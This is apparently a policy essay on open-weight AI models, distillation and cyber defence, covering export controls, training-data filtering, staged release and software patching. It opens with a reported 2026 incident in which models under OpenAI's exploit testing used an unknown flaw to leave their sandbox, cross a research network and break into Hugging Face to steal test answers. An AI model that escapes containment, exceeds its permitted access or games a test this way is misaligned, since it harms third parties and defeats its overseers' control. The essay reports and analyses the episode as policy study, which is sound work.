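The best-documented use of an open-weight model in defence began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters.

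The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software only through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

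The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

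Its staff first sent the logs to commercial models to work out what the attacker had done, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

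Hugging Face's staff switched to Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. It helped them finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords left the company's systems. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. It then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models.

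According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the guardrails had impaired defence and that American models should not refuse work that Chinese models will do. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more restrained, although its business depends on open models. It wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

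That advice is sensible, but the incident doesn't show that defenders need the newest open-weight model. Benefits, like harms, should be compared with the next-best option. If Hugging Face had already belonged to OpenAI's programme for defenders, GLM-5.2 might have added little except privacy. Without that access, the company's alternatives were an older open-weight model or several days of slower work, while it did not know whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

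GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse its requests, and an attacker would want it for the same reason. American agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling Claude Opus, so some of GLM-5.2's ability to help Hugging Face may have come from the family of models that had refused to do so.

The attack involved closed American models and did not involve distillation, open release or a state. Hansen (2026) still opens *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* with it, and argues that stopping Chinese distillation would give American developers more time to make their models safe. More time might help, but restricting Chinese companies would not have made OpenAI's test environment more secure.

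### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were based on a Chinese model. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by the end of that year.

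Nobody has a complete count of use, because people can run a downloaded model anywhere. One widely repeated figure shows how easily estimates grow. Luong cites a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for a rough estimate that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) attributes a narrower claim to the same firm, that 80% of startups *using open models* depend on Chinese ones. If a quarter of startups use open models, the narrower claim means:

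0.25 × 0.80 = 20% of all startups

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI work, which seems too high. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites May 2026 figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese companies had a little over 35% of use there, and American companies had over 52%. Even these figures may overstate the Chinese share because they leave out people who go directly to a provider such as OpenAI.

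The most downloaded models are not necessarily the dangerous ones. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model from ByteDance. A rule covering only the few models most capable of hacking would therefore leave most use of popular models unaffected, while a ban on all Chinese models would disrupt many businesses.

### Measures against copying

Governments and companies have proposed measures against almost every step of Anthropic's argument. Most of them can affect only future models.

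| Measure | What it acts on | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and degrading distillation | Copying | None |
| Sharing data between companies | Copying | None |
| Sanctions on developers | Copying | None |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Training of any strong model, copied or not | Can make large-scale use harder |
| Filtering training data | Loss of safeguards | None |
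| Testing and delaying release | Open release | None |
| Repairing software | Hacking by states and others | Reduces the harm they can do |

The companies that run the teacher models can act soonest. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic stopped customers from editing conversation history in October 2026 because people had used such edits to extract Claude's reasoning. It also separated its older and newer models more strictly. These changes give honest developers somewhat less flexibility.

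It is hard to tell how much such blocking achieves, since the new limits on chips could also explain Z.AI's delays in November. Partial success may not be enough, either. Suppose Anthropic had blocked 90% of the exchanges it attributes to MiniMax:

13 million × 0.10 = 1.3 million exchanges left

DeepSeek improved its small models this much with only 800,000 samples. The comparison is rough because its samples contained full reasoning and Claude's answers may not, but a developer can clearly learn a lot from the traffic that gets through. Providers can also degrade what they sell, for example by hiding the model's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that distillation defences "easily break" after reinforcement learning. Fedasiuk thinks nobody can enforce an outright ban, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

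Companies could catch more misuse by sharing what they see. An operator whom Anthropic bans can move to OpenAI the same day, and neither company may recognise the whole campaign from its own logs. Companies already exchange some information, since Anthropic was able to report that others had seen the same actors. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a bill in Congress would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation and would bring companies together on cyber defence. Nobody has published a measurement of how much sharing helps. The main danger is that one company's mistake could lock an innocent customer out of all of them.

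Hansen wants stronger penalties and supports House bill 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Congress had not passed by mid-November. She also wants the government to put Chinese developers involved in distillation on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, as Luong notes. The listing did not stop the company from releasing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download or, if the agencies' September advisory is right, from distilling American models on a large scale. It may still have slowed Z.AI by making chips harder to buy.

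Fedasiuk would aim sanctions at fraud, such as fake accounts and industrial-scale evasion, rather than at distillation itself. This seems the better target, because a broad law against distillation would also affect American companies that use it legitimately. Fedasiuk expects that even successful enforcement would only slow Chinese developers.

### Chips and remote computing

Limits on chips work whether or not a developer copies another developer's model. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting American chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed much of that route with a rule covering "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

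Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main requirements. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips going into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with an ultimate parent there. They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Commerce Department fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies operating in those five countries are exempt, so local firms will bear much of the burden.

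The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Moonshot expects that it would release models half as often without overseas computing, which suggests that the rule could matter a great deal at the frontier. It should matter much less for small models. Luong points out that American controls target the chips needed for the largest training runs, whereas small specialised models can run on less advanced hardware. The police cameras in Hangzhou and CopyCop's propaganda sites need only such models.

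Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic supports tighter controls and argues that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If Lambert is right that distillation is a shortcut to more computing power, a developer with fewer chips has more reason to copy. Chip limits may therefore work poorly unless American companies also get better at protecting their models.

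### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Filtering is the only safeguard in the table that can still work when users host the model themselves and try to remove the safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which it worked under these conditions without making the models worse at unrelated tasks.

Those results are encouraging for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from what most customers want. Hacking is much harder to address because attackers and paying customers want the same coding skills, and no developer has shown that it can remove the harmful uses while keeping the legitimate ones. For surveillance, there is hardly anything to filter, because summarising messages for the police takes the same skill as summarising them for a manager.

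Filtering has other limits. With datasets this large, developers can't be sure they have found every dangerous document, and researchers don't yet know which documents produce which abilities. A user can also give the model the missing information later by connecting it to a search tool. Distillation could also reintroduce dangerous knowledge if a developer carefully filters its own data but then trains on answers from a teacher model that had learned the dangerous material.

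Z.AI, an accused Chinese developer, endorses filtering in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers are mostly Western, also describes filtering as promising. Z.AI's endorsement doesn't show that it filters its own models for hacking skill.

### Testing first and releasing later

Because nobody can undo a release, developers have good reason to test a model first and to wait if the results are worrying. Testing only the original model isn't enough, since the users of greatest concern will modify it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own safeguards, retrain a copy for harmful work, and judge the release by the most dangerous version they can produce. Under their three-zone system, developers publish green-zone models, release yellow-zone models gradually or only to approved users, and hold back red-zone models. Tse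 and colleagues also argue that open-weight models should reach the stricter zones at a lower level of ability than closed ones, since developers can't intervene once the weights are out.

Z.AI followed part of this plan with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then gave other users access through its own service, and published the weights two weeks after announcing the model. Nobody has reported what the partners found or whether the delay prevented any harm. A developer can fix some flaws in a product in two weeks, but that gives the rest of the world very little time to prepare.

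The developer would lose customers and publicity with a longer delay, which is a strong reason to keep it short if competitors don't wait. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a process for government review of frontier models before release. Chatham House calls the American approval windows voluntary, and notes that the Hugging Face attack happened inside a company, before any such review would have begun. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise blame poor containment for the attack, so reviewing releases cannot replace secure testing.

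### Repairing software during the lag

If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill several months after closed ones, defenders can use the closed models during those months to find and repair security flaws. This approach does not depend on catching anyone who copies a model, and it also protects against attackers who use closed models.

AI has helped defenders in individual cases. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They also warn that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

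A simple calculation shows why a few months can be too short. Suppose a software maker needs two months to produce a fix, and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines then install it every two months. When an equally capable open-weight model arrives, the share still exposed is:

after 4 months: 0.5^(2/2) = 50%

after 7 months: 0.5^(5/2) ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, but the organisations slowest to update their systems are a real problem. Many have few staff and run old systems that are hard to update. A state trying to get into a particular ministry may need only one such system.

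Defenders also lose part of the lag whenever they can't use the best closed models. The June export order kept Fable from foreign users for 19 days, and Hugging Face had requests refused during an attack. Vetted access could help at little risk if companies approve defenders, including foreign ones, before an emergency. The NCSC and OpenAI support wider use of AI in defence. Repairs would not protect against propaganda, or against surveillance by a government that can order companies to hand over data.

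### What the law covers now

No country discussed here has a general ban on publishing model weights. As of October 2026 the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation or adopted a comprehensive policy on it, according to Zhou. Instead it relied on limits to government purchases, technical defences at the companies, and support for American competitors. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An American rule from January 2025 put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on those of open models. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later.

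The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, but may still publish the weights. These duties depend on the model's scale and abilities, and can apply whether or not it was distilled from another model.

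In July 2026, when British companies could still use Chinese open-weight models, Chatham House urged the UK government not to follow any American ban. It argued that a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford the fees charged by the largest American developers.

China's government has promoted open models since at least 2017. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties, well short of a ban. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that official support may not last, and that a serious incident could lead the government to restrict open release quickly. One of the operators who used DeepSeek and Qwen broke into a district government in Beijing, which would give the national government a reason to impose restrictions.

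### The case for restriction and the case for openness

A Western government could forbid its own companies to publish weights, or forbid its residents to use Chinese models. Neither ban would stop Moonshot from publishing its next Kimi model, or Russian military intelligence from downloading it. Nor is either ban needed to protect Claude from copying, since Anthropic can close fake accounts and the United States can punish fraud without restricting the publication of honestly trained models. Ending the distillation of Claude, however, would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model by other means and releasing it.

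The case for restriction is strongest for the most capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's networks and refused nothing, and Moonshot cannot recall it. Most people who benefit from open weights use much smaller models, and Hugging Face was able to carry out its investigation with an older, weaker model. Delaying the open release of only the few models with the strongest hacking skills, by perhaps six months or a year, would preserve most of the benefits and give defenders more time.

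This is persuasive as advice to developers, but much less so as a law that binds only Western ones. If American companies wait and Moonshot doesn't, state hackers lose almost nothing and everyone else has another reason to choose Kimi. Earlier software controls are also discouraging. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added hacking software to their list. The wording also hindered researchers who reported flaws across borders, and the countries narrowed it after the researchers protested.

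Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model like K3.1 Pro, whereas many programmers could write encryption software at home. An agreement to test and delay the strongest models, whether among those companies or between the US and Chinese governments, is therefore more realistic than stopping the spread of encryption was. But it would have to include the Chinese developers and be in place before the models are released, since weights are as easy to copy as any other file.

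The argument for openness is strongest when access to closed models fails. In June 2026 a government order cut off allied users, and a month later safeguards blocked the victim of an attack. If every strong model were closed, a few companies and two governments could decide who gets to defend themselves with AI. Open weights give a ministry in a small country, or a company under attack, a model that nobody can take away during an emergency.

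However, the hardware requirements favour powerful organisations. An intelligence service can run K3.1 Pro privately, but a village school or a small clinic can't, and small organisations are often the least able to repair their systems. Vetted access to a closed model would probably help them more than open weights too large for their computers. Still, users of open weights don't all need their own hardware. A local company could host K3.1 Pro for a thousand clinics, monitor it for misuse, and keep the service running even if the US or Chinese government objected.
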